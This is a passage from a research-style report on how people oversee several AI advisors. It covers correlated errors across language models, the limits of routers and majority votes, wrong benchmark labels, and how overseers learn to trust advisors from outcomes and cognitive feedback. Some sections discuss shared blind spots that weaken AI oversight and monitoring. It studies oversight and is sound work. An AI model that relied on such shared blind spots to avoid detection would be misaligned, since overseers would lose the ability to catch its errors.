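Chen measured this ceiling for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models had answered 330 of the problems, and all were wrong on 17 of those. This all-wrong rate of 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%) puts the ceiling at 94.8%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, so choosing perfectly among the models for each problem would have added 11.2 percentage points. A smaller panel drawn from these models would have an all-wrong rate at least as high on the same problems.

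Standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted an all-wrong rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. The models did not underestimate the rate for pairs, but the underestimate grew with the size of the panel. Pairwise figures may therefore be much less misleading for three advisors than for 67, though the table above shows how misleading they can be in principle.

Chen tested four routers, programs that read a question and choose which model should answer it, and none clearly beat always using the best model. The routers chose among 15 models on a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The best model scored 92.3% on this mix, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. A simple router trained on the wording of the questions scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best model, a difference well within chance.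 Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. The fourth router, a language model that read each question together with a short description of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

That last result is a reason for caution about track-record summaries, because a general account of each model's strengths led to the same decisions as a naive rule that uses only the overall score. Chen's explanation is that the question alone carries little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree. But the test was narrow, since only 4.4 points were available to gain and the router chose a model before seeing any answers. A clinician sees all three recommendations and their stated probabilities, and could also have a record of how each advisor did on similar scans.

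Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote scored 2 points lower on the mixed questions and 10 points lower on a harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among models of similar accuracy on the harder set, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain was smaller and uncertain on MATH-500, where the models' errors overlapped more.

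The ceiling does not apply to an overseer who can judge the case herself. If A, B and C all return no, the clinician can still look at the scan and order a review. She can learn from the all-wrong rate how often her own reading is the only remaining protection.

### More accurate models make more similar errors

More accurate models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make tend to overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

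If advisors B and C answer only yes or no, measuring how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong is useless. Each scan has only one possible wrong answer, so the rate is always 100%. The clinician needs to know how often both are wrong on the same scan.

Accurate models also often agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similarity measure that removes this chance agreement. The study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that have since been surpassed, so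 they show a trend among older models but not its size among current ones.

Two advisors' errors can be more strongly correlated yet coincide less often if the advisors are more accurate. Suppose two advisors are each wrong on 20% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of cases. Two better advisors, each wrong on 10% of cases with a correlation of 0.6, are both wrong on only 6.4%. However, the second advisor disagrees with 56% of the first one's mistakes in the weaker pair and only 36% in the better pair. The better pair is therefore safer overall, but disagreement between its advisors reveals a smaller share of their mistakes.

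*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) separates the effects of error rates and error correlation on how often two advisors are both wrong. This joint error rate equals the product of their individual error rates plus a term that grows with their error correlation. If the advisors have error rates of 10% and 5%, their joint error rate can range from 0.5% when errors are independent to 5% when they overlap as much as possible. The experiments covered 15 models judging whether claims were true, and used small classifiers to read each verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell,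 but joint acceptance was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it comes from a different vendor, the loss in accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit of less correlated errors.

A recent legal test shows how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a large panel's majority vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so the majority vote would have been right on roughly 98% of questions if their errors had been independent. It was right on 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On questions that some models missed, those models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

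### Wrong labels and unchecked agreement

All of these figures depend on the answer key. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about the running time of computer code, analyzes what happens when the key is wrong. When every model faces the same question, a bad label lowers all their scores together, so its effect largely cancels out when researchers compare two models.

Wrong labels can inflate measures of shared error rather than averaging out. Suppose three advisors are each right on 95% of scans and err independently, but 3% of the labels in the log are wrong. On the mislabeled scans, the log records correct answers as errors. It would therefore show all three advisors wrong on 2.6% of scans, when the true rate is about 0.01%, and an error correlation of 0.33 between advisors, when the true correlation is zero.

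Such labels are common in benchmarks. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 popular tests by hand. In most of them, faulty questions or labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But genuine shared failures remained after the cleanup. For example, most of the models tested misread a simple sentence about coffee stirred with a pen, taking the thing that "got full of ink" to be the pen.

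*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels by finding questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. Among the 200 most suspicious questions from 114 models' results, 95% had wrong labels. But another AI model made most of those judgments, and it may share the tested models' blind spots. Land and Bikel also warn that the same pattern appears when weak models guess and strong models all choose a tempting wrong answer. The models' responses alone therefore cannot show whether a label is wrong.

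The Colombian test contains a small example of the difficulty. All 15 models missed five questions. Manrique and colleagues found that one required a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested legal doctrine. The other two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which looks more like a real weakness of the models. The share of questions that every model missed, 1.6%, could therefore be less than half that if only fair questions are counted.

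Experts can correct this kind of mistake with modest effort by reviewing the cases where every advisor was marked wrong. In the example with 3% bad labels, a log of 1,000 scans would contain about 26 cases to recheck. The opposite mistake is harder to find, because a case doesn't look like an error if the label matches the advisors' shared wrong answer.

A study can fail to detect errors that all its readers share. The hospital study *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations that two radiologists and three AI systems checked for bleeding in the brain. All five readers called 3,517 examinations negative. Experts adjudicated the other 385 and confirmed 176 cases of bleeding, including eight that both radiologists had missed and at least one AI system had caught. Any bleed that all five readers missed would be among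 the 3,517 negatives, so the study could not count it.

Checking only the scans on which two yes/no advisors disagree is enough to rank them, but it doesn't measure the errors they share. To estimate those, a hospital also has to check a random sample of the scans on which they agree. If experts check 300 such scans and find no error, the true error rate among agreed scans is probably below 1%. For a rare and dangerous condition, even that limit may be too high, since 1% of 3,517 examinations would be 35 missed bleeds, compared with 176 confirmed ones.

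Some errors that language models share can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked models about each separately. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses every case in which both models are consistently wrong.

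Even a perfectly labeled benchmark would not provide the clinician's all-wrong rate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* sampled equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, a mix that may differ from an ordinary day's work. The form of the question also matters. When Chen gave 52 models a set of graduate science questions with answer options, at least one model was right on each of the 130 questions that all had answered. On 79 of the same questions without the options, 18 models were all wrong on 12.7%. Part of that difference may come from the smaller panel, which has fewer chances to include a right answer. The rate also depended on the grading. It was 3.8% if Chen accepted an answer that any one of five AI graders approved, and 24.1% if all five had to approve it. A hospital therefore needs to measure shared errors on its own scans, with the versions of A, B and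 C that it uses.

### Reporting joint results on the same cases

The most useful record lists the three advisors' recommendations and the correct answer for every scan. Separate accuracy figures cannot show how often the advisors are wrong on the same scans. From the joint record, a hospital can calculate each advisor's accuracy, the pairwise correlations, how often all three are wrong and how often the majority is right, so it does not have to decide in advance which of these measures matters.

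Suppose the hospital has such a record for 1,000 scans, and A, B and C are right on 80%, 75% and 75% of them, as before. B and C are both wrong on 180 scans, and A's errors are independent of theirs.

| How the advisors voted | Scans | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 580 | 544 | 36 |
| A alone against B and C | 280 | 136 | 144 |
| B alone against A and C | 70 | 56 | 14 |
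| C alone against A and B | 70 | 56 | 14 |

All three advisors are wrong 3.6% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 94% of the time. A two-to-one vote is right 80% of the time if A is in the majority, but only 49% of the time if B and C outvote A. The clinician can look up how often a vote like the one she sees is right without understanding correlation. This helps because people tend to count agreeing advisors as separate evidence even when they share errors.

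Each row still needs enough cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that its effective number of advisors settled after about 200 items, but measuring rare joint failures takes more. In one of Chen's tests, all 15 models were wrong on 6 of 200 questions, a rate of 3.0% with an interval from 1.1% to 6.4%. A long enough log should also separate the scans on which only A said yes from those on which only A said no, because the two can call for quite different responses.

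On the example scan, A's answer is yes, while B and C both answer no. In the joint record, A was right on 144 of the 280 scans where it disagreed with both B and C, or 51%, with a plausible range from 45% to 57%. If that figure also holds when A's lone answer is yes, the clinician has almost no reason, based on the record, to think either answer more likely. Because missing an urgent scan does 20 times as much harm as a needless review, she should order the review.

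## What overseers learn from outcomes alone

A clinician without any summary of the record still has her own experience of A, B and C. If she learns the correct answer for each scan soon after deciding, she receives outcome feedback. Cognitive feedback would instead summarize how features of the scans relate to urgency and how she uses them. A summary is only worth producing if she learns more from it than from this experience, or learns it sooner.

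### Picking and silencing AI agents

The best evidence on overseers with several AIs comes from the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran. In these, 23 players in nine teams chose from 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. The teams took turns picking agents before each round or game. The agents had uninformative nicknames, so the picks could reflect only what the teams had seen or heard during play.

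The teams' picks roughly followed the agents' performance. In the in-person tournament, the correlation between the teams' ranking of the agents and the points the agents earned was 0.76. Online it was 0.57, which could be chance with only eight agents. The in-person teams also talked more about the agents, so some of their knowledge may have come from gossip.

In one phase of the game, a moderator read out clues that became steadily easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost points and none of its members could try that question again. A team could mute an agent, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

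An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team muted it. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting any agents, and those eight achieved an estimated 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came late. The other 18% came early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. Teams can do well despite bad timing because muting a poor agent a few questions late still avoids its later mistakes.

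Muting an agent too early is harder to correct, because its team never sees the later good interruptions that might have changed the team's mind. One vivid mistake can be enough to make a team want to mute an agent. After an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it.

### Choosing between two suggestions

In the other phase, teams could revise their own answers after seeing both agents' suggestions. Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one was right.

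Teams that started out wrong failed to adopt an available right answer in only 3.9% of 998 cases. But about half of these failures (20) came from the 31 cases in which one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Teams that started out with the right answer gave it up in eight of the 62 cases in which neither agent agreed with them.

One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and noted why teams revised their answers. In 375 revisions, the team adopted an answer that both agents had given, and that answer was right every time. However, this count leaves out questions on which neither the team nor either agent had the right answer, where agreement is most misleading.

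In the other 307 revisions, the players relied on their own knowledge about three quarters of the time, and were right in 91% of those cases. They relied on an agent's reputation in only about 13 revisions, nine of them correctly, and on stated confidence, which was barely better than chance, in about 11. The players mostly judged the answers rather than the agents. A clinician can do the same on scans she reads well, but on unfamiliar ones she would depend much more on what she knows about A, B and C.

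When the two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later. Some of this improvement is probably learning, but the questions also changed from round to round. The starting figure is worse than choosing at random, so it may exaggerate the gain.

Evidence also suggests that people can learn to correct a single AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's stated confidence and, over repeated trials, became better at predicting whether its answer was right. The clinician would have to learn three such corrections at once.

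### When the answers never arrive

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how learning the correct answers affects whether people follow an advisor. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions with one advisor, which was an AI in most of the experiments. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time (helpful), half the time, or never (unhelpful). When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. When they didn't, they followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

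Even when people were given the answers, they learned to make only coarse distinctions between AIs from four conversations. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an AI that had always been right shifted people's confidence more than one that had been right half the time. But the difference in how often people changed their answers could have been due to chance.

People can sometimes tell good advisors from bad ones without ever seeing the answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, explain how. The simplest clue is agreement. Suppose a person is right with probability *a*, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and they err independently. On a yes/no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

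*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If the clinician is right on 70% of scans, she will agree with A, which is right on 80%, on 62% of scans, and with B, which is right on 75%, on 60%. A five-point gap in accuracy therefore produces only a two-point gap in agreement. If each advisor read a separate set of scans, she would need about 9,300 scans per advisor to detect the difference between them reliably, compared with 1,100 if she knew the correct answers.

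The gap is multiplied by 2*a* − 1, which is zero for a person who is right only half the time, so that person can learn nothing from agreement. This may be why participants learned so little without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, who deliberately chose hard questions. People in a trial run answered just 47% of them correctly.

Overseers also cannot tell from plain agreement that an advisor is more accurate than they are. A perfect advisor would agree with the clinician only on the 70% of scans she judges correctly, so it would look no more accurate than she is.

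Her own confidence can help with both problems. Under what Pescetelli and Yeung call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, she reads the scan and notes how sure she is before seeing the advice. She then adjusts her trust in the advisor based on whether it agrees with her and how sure she was. If she is 80% sure and the advisor disagrees, it has only a 20% chance of being right, so her trust should fall a good deal. If she is 55% sure, the chance is 45%, and her trust should barely change. Over many scans, she comes to trust the advisors that agree with her when she is sure. This works better because those scans are more informative. The gap in agreement between A and B is 4.5 points on scans that she reads correctly 95% of the time, but only half a point on scans that she reads correctly 55% of the time.

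Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people judge which of two boxes held more dots. Computer-generated advisors with human faces and voices gave advice that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisors influenced people more, whether or not participants got feedback. This took hundreds of trials, though, and the advisors erred independently of the participants.

### Advisors who share the overseer's mistakes

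Agreement is misleading when an advisor makes the same mistakes as the person. In a second experiment, one advisor was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it repeated five out of six of their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time, because it contradicted five out of six of their mistakes. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, though accuracy had some effect on how far they followed the advice. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still gave some extra trust to advisors who agreed with them.

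A third experiment showed that confidence can mislead people too. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but one agreed more when the participant was confident. Without feedback, participants rated this advisor highest, although its lead over one of the others could have been due to chance. With feedback, they rated it lowest.

If the clinician and B both miss the same kind of faint bleed, B will confirm her reading on the scans where she most needs a warning. A, which catches those bleeds, will disagree with her and look like the unreliable advisor.

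The same bias can affect whom people choose to consult. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people. Participants tried two computer-generated advisors and then chose which one to hear from on each question. One task again used dots, and the other asked about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often participants chose the advisor named first. An asterisk marks rates that could be due to chance.

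| Choice of advisor | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

Without feedback, people leaned toward the advisor who agreed with them more. When agreement and accuracy conflicted, some people always chose the accurate advisor, some always chose the agreeing one, and many chose each some of the time. With feedback, most chose the accurate advisor.

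Even with feedback, people made imperfect use of what they had seen. In the dates task, one advisor was right 80% of the time and the other 59%, and participants saw 15 questions with each before choosing between them. An exact tally would have put the better advisor ahead 86% of the time, but participants chose it only 67% of the time. Some may have chosen the other advisor out of curiosity, but a written tally would probably have helped.

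### Starting expectations

People have to decide how much to trust an AI before they have seen it perform. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose one of two AI agents to pick lotteries for them. One agent worked from the person's 13 earlier choices and the other from the person's written instructions. An agent did well if it picked what the person would have picked.

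Eighty-two percent of participants delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But when the two agents' results differed, only 56% had chosen the better one, which is not distinguishable from guessing. Picking the better agent was difficult because the agents performed similarly, matching 74% and 71% of people's choices on average, and each comparison used only 13 lotteries. Because most people acted on their expectations, a record that corrected those expectations could have changed their decisions.

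Starting expectations probably also shaped the results of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), which estimated how people weight two sources shown together. In a forecasting game, 69 participants made a first forecast, saw scripted recommendations from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", and then made a final forecast. The final forecasts fitted a weighted average with 0.35 on the person's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI.

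Participants saw the outcome after each round, but they had encountered each source only a few times, so these weights provide little evidence about how people learn from a track record. The weights also pool all participants' forecasts, so they don't show whether individuals combined the sources or selected one. The small preference for the enterprise AI is doubtful too, because when each source appeared alone, participants gave more weight to the enterprise AI on one measure and slightly more to the personal AI on another.

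In one set of later rounds, participants would have done better to ignore their own forecasts and average the two AIs' recommendations equally. That average missed the outcome by 25.0 units, while participants' final forecasts missed by 30.3. The evidence is thin because each person contributed only one such round.

### Small differences, rare errors and unseen outcomes

People in these experiments noticed large differences in overall quality, such as 80% accuracy against 59%, when they learned the correct answers promptly. None of the experiments tested a gap as small as the five points between A and B. Even with a written log, a hospital may need about 470 shared scans with known answers to detect that gap reliably, and a clinician working from memory would presumably need more.

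Rare errors are also hard to learn about from experience. Suppose B fails on a type of scan that makes up 1% of the clinician's work. After 100 scans, there is a 37% chance that she has seen none of that type. When she sees one, she may take the error for bad luck, because it takes several cases to reveal a pattern.

The worse advisor can look better when the clinician doesn't see every outcome. Of the two hypothetical systems from earlier, X has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 45%, while Y has rates of 55% and 5%. Suppose the clinician follows each system's advice for 1,000 scans, of which 100 are urgent, and learns the truth only about scans that she sends for review. X flags 500 scans and is right about 95 of them, or 19%. Y flags 100 and is right about 55. She doesn't see that X missed five urgent scans and Y missed 45. Y therefore looks better to her, although it does almost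 twice as much harm.

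## Cognitive feedback and what it adds to outcomes

Suppose the clinician learns that the example scan was urgent, so A was right and B and C were wrong. One outcome doesn't show whether this was typical, or whether she has been giving B too much weight for months. Cognitive feedback shows such patterns by summarizing many cases. It grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied how people use observable signs to judge things they cannot observe directly.

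### The lens model

Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens, with the truth a person wants to know on one side and the person's judgment on the other. Between them are cues, observable signs that are each only partly related to the truth. Researchers measure how the cues relate to the truth and to the person's judgments, then compare the two sets of relationships.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes a study by Einhorn in which three pathologists judged the severity of each patient's Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, using nine features as cues. The correlation between their judgments and how many months the patients survived was −0.001. That figure alone doesn't show what went wrong. The slides may contain little information about survival, the pathologists may have relied on the wrong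 features, or they may have judged similar slides differently.

To separate these explanations, researchers fit two formulas to the same cases. One is the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the truth, and the other is the weighted sum that best predicts the person's judgments. The lens model equation connects them:

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

- *r*ₐ is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the truth.
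- *R*ₑ is predictability, the highest correlation with the truth that any weighted sum of the cues can reach.
- *R*ₛ is consistency, the correlation between the person's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It equals one if the person applies the same weights every time.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals one if the person's weights are the best ones.
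- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the person knows something useful that the weighted cues miss.

The square roots measure how much of the truth and of the judgments the weighted sums leave unexplained, and so how much *C* can matter.

### AI recommendations as cues

Each AI recommendation is a cue for the overseer, and her weights describe how she uses it. Suppose the clinician rates the urgency of every scan from 0 to 100 after seeing three yes/no recommendations. As before, half of the scans are urgent, A is right on 80% and B and C on 75% each, and their errors are independent. A's answers then correlate 0.60 with the truth, and B's and C's correlate 0.50 each. The best weighted sum gives A about 41% of the weight and B and C about 29% each. This sum has a correlation of *R*ₑ = 0.74 with the truth.

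Suppose the clinician relies most on B, with weights of 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. Her weighted sum has a correlation of 0.91 with the best weighted sum. She also rates scans with the same three votes differently from day to day, so her consistency is 0.80. If *C* is zero, her achievement is 0.91 × 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.54. The table shows what she would gain by changing her weights, her consistency or both.

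| How the clinician rates scans | *G* | *R*ₛ | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans on B, inconsistent | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Best weights, equally inconsistent | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Leans on B, perfectly consistent | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal weights, perfectly consistent | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Best weights, perfectly consistent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

She would gain more from becoming consistent than from correcting her weights. The figures are invented, but they fit a general finding from lens-model research, reported in *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, that inconsistency usually limits human judgment more than systematic bias does. Equal weights also do almost as well as the best weights in this example, as they often do in statistical forecasting.

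However, the clinician can also look at the scan. If *C* is 0.40 because she notices things that the three systems miss, the second term of the equation adds 0.16 and her achievement rises from 0.54 to 0.70. Some of her apparent inconsistency came from using her own knowledge. If she ignored that knowledge and applied her old weights mechanically, her achievement would fall slightly, to 0.67.

Kaufmann and colleagues report an average *C* of only 0.08 in earlier research, which suggests that people usually have little such knowledge. But in many lens-model studies, people judged written profiles, so the cues included most of what they could know. A clinician who sees the image has much more information than the three recommendations, so her *C* could be larger, and feedback that counts every departure from fixed weights as a mistake could do harm.

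The model measures correlation, so a clinician who rated every scan 20 points too high would get the same score as one who didn't. It also ignores that some errors do more harm than others. If a tenth of scans are urgent, the answers of system X from earlier correlate with the truth at 0.30 and those of system Y at 0.50, yet Y does more harm because it misses more urgent scans. For yes/no advisors, hit rates and false-alarm rates are therefore a better basis for feedback than correlations.

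Recommendations can also affect more than the weights. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats any information from an AI as a cue that can shape how a person reasons, not only whether they accept a recommendation. For example, A's yes may prompt the clinician to look again at one corner of the image. A formula fitted to her final ratings would count the result as weight on A, even if what she saw there determined her rating.

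### The three parts of cognitive feedback

Researchers divide cognitive feedback into task information, cognitive information and functional validity information. The table gives an example of each for the clinician who relies on B.

| Part | What it describes | What the clinician might read |
|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the truth | "A was right on 80% of scans, and B and C on 75% each. The best weights are about 41% for A and 29% each for B and C." |
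| Cognitive information | How the person uses the cues | "Your ratings gave 20% of the weight to A, 60% to B and 20% to C. You often rated scans with the same votes differently." |
| Functional validity information | How the person's judgments compare with the truth | "Your ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with urgency. Your weights matched the best ones at 0.91." |

A track record of the advisors is task information. A hospital can compute it once and give it to every clinician who uses the same systems on similar scans. To produce the other two parts, it must also log each clinician's ratings and analyze them separately, which takes many cases. With 100 rated scans, the clinician's estimated 20% weight on A would have a plausible range of about 8% to 32%. Scans on which all three systems agree don't help show which of them she follows, and they made up 580 of the 1,000 scans in the joint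 record described earlier.

People describe their own judgments poorly, which might suggest that they badly need cognitive information. In the Brunswik Society newsletter, Mandeep Dhami (2000) reports a study of bail decisions by English magistrates, most of them lay judges. All were highly confident, but most gave inconsistent answers when they judged the same cases twice. The cues that appeared to drive their decisions differed from those they said they used, and they underreported their use of cues that had no legal standing.

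Dhami also found that a simple rule predicted the magistrates' decisions better than weighted sums did. The rule checks a few cues in order of importance and stops at the first one that points to a punitive decision. A clinician could work the same way, ordering a review as soon as A returns yes and looking at B only if A returns no. Feedback that she gives A 60% of the weight would then describe her decisions poorly and be hard for her to use.

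### The baseball experiments

Still, task information may be enough. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, set out to test a suggestion from a 1989 review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor that only this part of cognitive feedback improves performance. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams won, using several cues about each team. The students returned a week later, received feedback and made the predictions again. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of five conditions:

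- no feedback
- task information only
- cognitive information only
- task information and cognitive information
- all three parts.

All three groups that received task information did better than the group without feedback. Their predictions tracked the teams' wins better and came closer to the actual numbers. Students who received only cognitive information never did better than those without feedback. Adding cognitive information to task information didn't help, and neither did adding both other parts.

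The evidence that the additions were useless is weaker than the evidence that task information helped, because the experiment had only about 27 students in each condition. With so few, it could reliably detect an extra benefit only if it was large, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation or more.

In *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates, all of whom received feedback in one of the same four combinations. Half saw the feedback as text and numbers, and half saw it as graphs. Half also received extra explanation. Task information was again necessary for improvement. Neither the format nor the extra explanation made much difference to performance or to students' reactions, and neither did any combination of these factors. With about 160 students per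 format, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of a third of a standard deviation, but it could have missed a smaller advantage for either format.

One likely reason that people who don't know their own weights gain nothing from learning them is that cognitive information doesn't tell them what the weights should be. A clinician who reads that she gives B 60% of the weight can't tell whether that is too much. If she reads that B should get 29%, she can adopt that weight without knowing her old one. The baseball students also had little reason to defend their habits. But a magistrate who believes that she follows the law, or a clinician who believes that she treats the systems evenly, might need to see contrary evidence before changing anything.

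In the 1992 experiment, students in the different conditions rated their feedback as similarly understandable and helpful, even though only some of it improved their predictions. A hospital that asks its clinicians which summary they find most helpful could therefore easily choose one that doesn't improve their predictions.

Domain experts may gain less from task information than students do. *On the effectiveness of cognitive feedback from an interface agent* (1997) gave ten experts problems in diagnosing faults in complex industrial machinery. A computer system retrieved similar past cases, and a software agent supplied task information. The information affected neither the experts' performance nor their mental effort. A study of ten people can miss even a sizeable benefit, but it is also plausible that the information didn't help because the experts already knew how the cues related to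 the faults. A radiologist similarly knows what a bleed looks like but is much less likely to know which bleeds advisor B misses, so she could still learn from a record of the advisors.

### When outcomes are enough

Task information helps most when people have no good way to guess it. Adelman (1981), in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, compared cognitive feedback with outcome feedback under three conditions that differed in how well the task's content matched the real relations between cues and truth. When the content did not indicate those relations, people given cognitive feedback judged more accurately than those given outcome feedback. This held even when the cues predicted the truth perfectly.

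Because the cues predicted outcomes perfectly, bad luck can't explain why people struggled to work out the weights from individual cases. With three cues, they had to compare many cases in which several things changed at once. The finding also suggests that outcomes may be enough when the meaning of the cues already leads people to roughly the right weights. Someone who predicts baseball wins, for example, can guess that scoring more runs helps. A product name gives a clinician no similar hint about whether A or B is better on children's scans, so her situation is closer to the condition in which cognitive feedback had the advantage.

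Outcome feedback can make judgment worse. Sieck and Arkes cite a study by Hammond, Summers and Deane in which people who received the correct answers did worse than people who didn't, possibly because even the best strategy sometimes gives a wrong answer when the cues are imperfect, and people abandon it when it does. For example, if A, B and C err independently, the majority vote is the best rule but is wrong on almost 14% of scans. A clinician who changes her rule after each error will rarely keep the best one for long. If she knew from a summary that the rule should fail about one time in seven, she would have less reason to drop it.

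### Feedback about an automated aid

Unlike baseball statistics, which are passive measurements, an AI system makes its own judgments. Researchers can therefore apply the lens model to the system too, to find out which cues it relies on, how consistently it uses them and how closely its estimates follow the truth.

Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz tested the value of such information in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008). Participants identified aircraft with the help of an automated aid whose estimates varied in quality, and some also received feedback about the aid based on the lens model. Better aids improved performance and affected participants' trust. Participants who received the feedback performed significantly better than those who didn't, and they could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's actual quality more closely.

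This is the closest experimental evidence that cognitive feedback can help people use an automated advisor. Participants used a single, simple aid, so they decided how far to trust it but never had to choose between it and another. The result on trust is still relevant to several advisors, because the lens-model information helped participants distinguish good aids from bad ones. A general warning about automation might have lowered trust in both.

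An aid's errors can come from the wrong weights or from inconsistency. Both can produce the same accuracy figure, but the best response differs. Suppose B consistently overrates the urgency of scans from an older machine. A clinician who knows this can correct for it and still benefit from B's judgment. If B's answers on those scans are erratic instead, no correction will recover the lost information, and she can only rely on B less for those scans.

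Information about the conditions in which an aid works can help too. Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013), in *The Effect of Information Analysis Automation Display Content on Human Judgment Performance*, asked 32 people to judge how likely two aircraft were to come into conflict in a simplified air traffic task. The participants and the automated aid worked from noisy sensor data. Seeing the aid's judgment improved everyone's achievement. Participants who also saw how much the cues varied did better than those who saw only the aid's judgment. With that information, a person can tell when an aid is working from poor data. For the clinician, the equivalent might be a note that the image is blurred and that all three systems depend on its quality.

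Building on Seong and Bisantz's research, *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) proposes giving each member of a larger group of people and automated systems information about how the others judge and how well they perform, before they work together. This is very close to a track record for several AI advisors. But the experiment behind the proposal tested a single human judge, so it doesn't show whether people could avoid mixing up several such descriptions.

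### Knowing one's own accuracy

People may not use an aid even when they know how accurate it is. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a study in which physicians in one emergency room had to use a formula for detecting a type of heart disease. When its use became optional, they consulted it for only 2.8% of patients.

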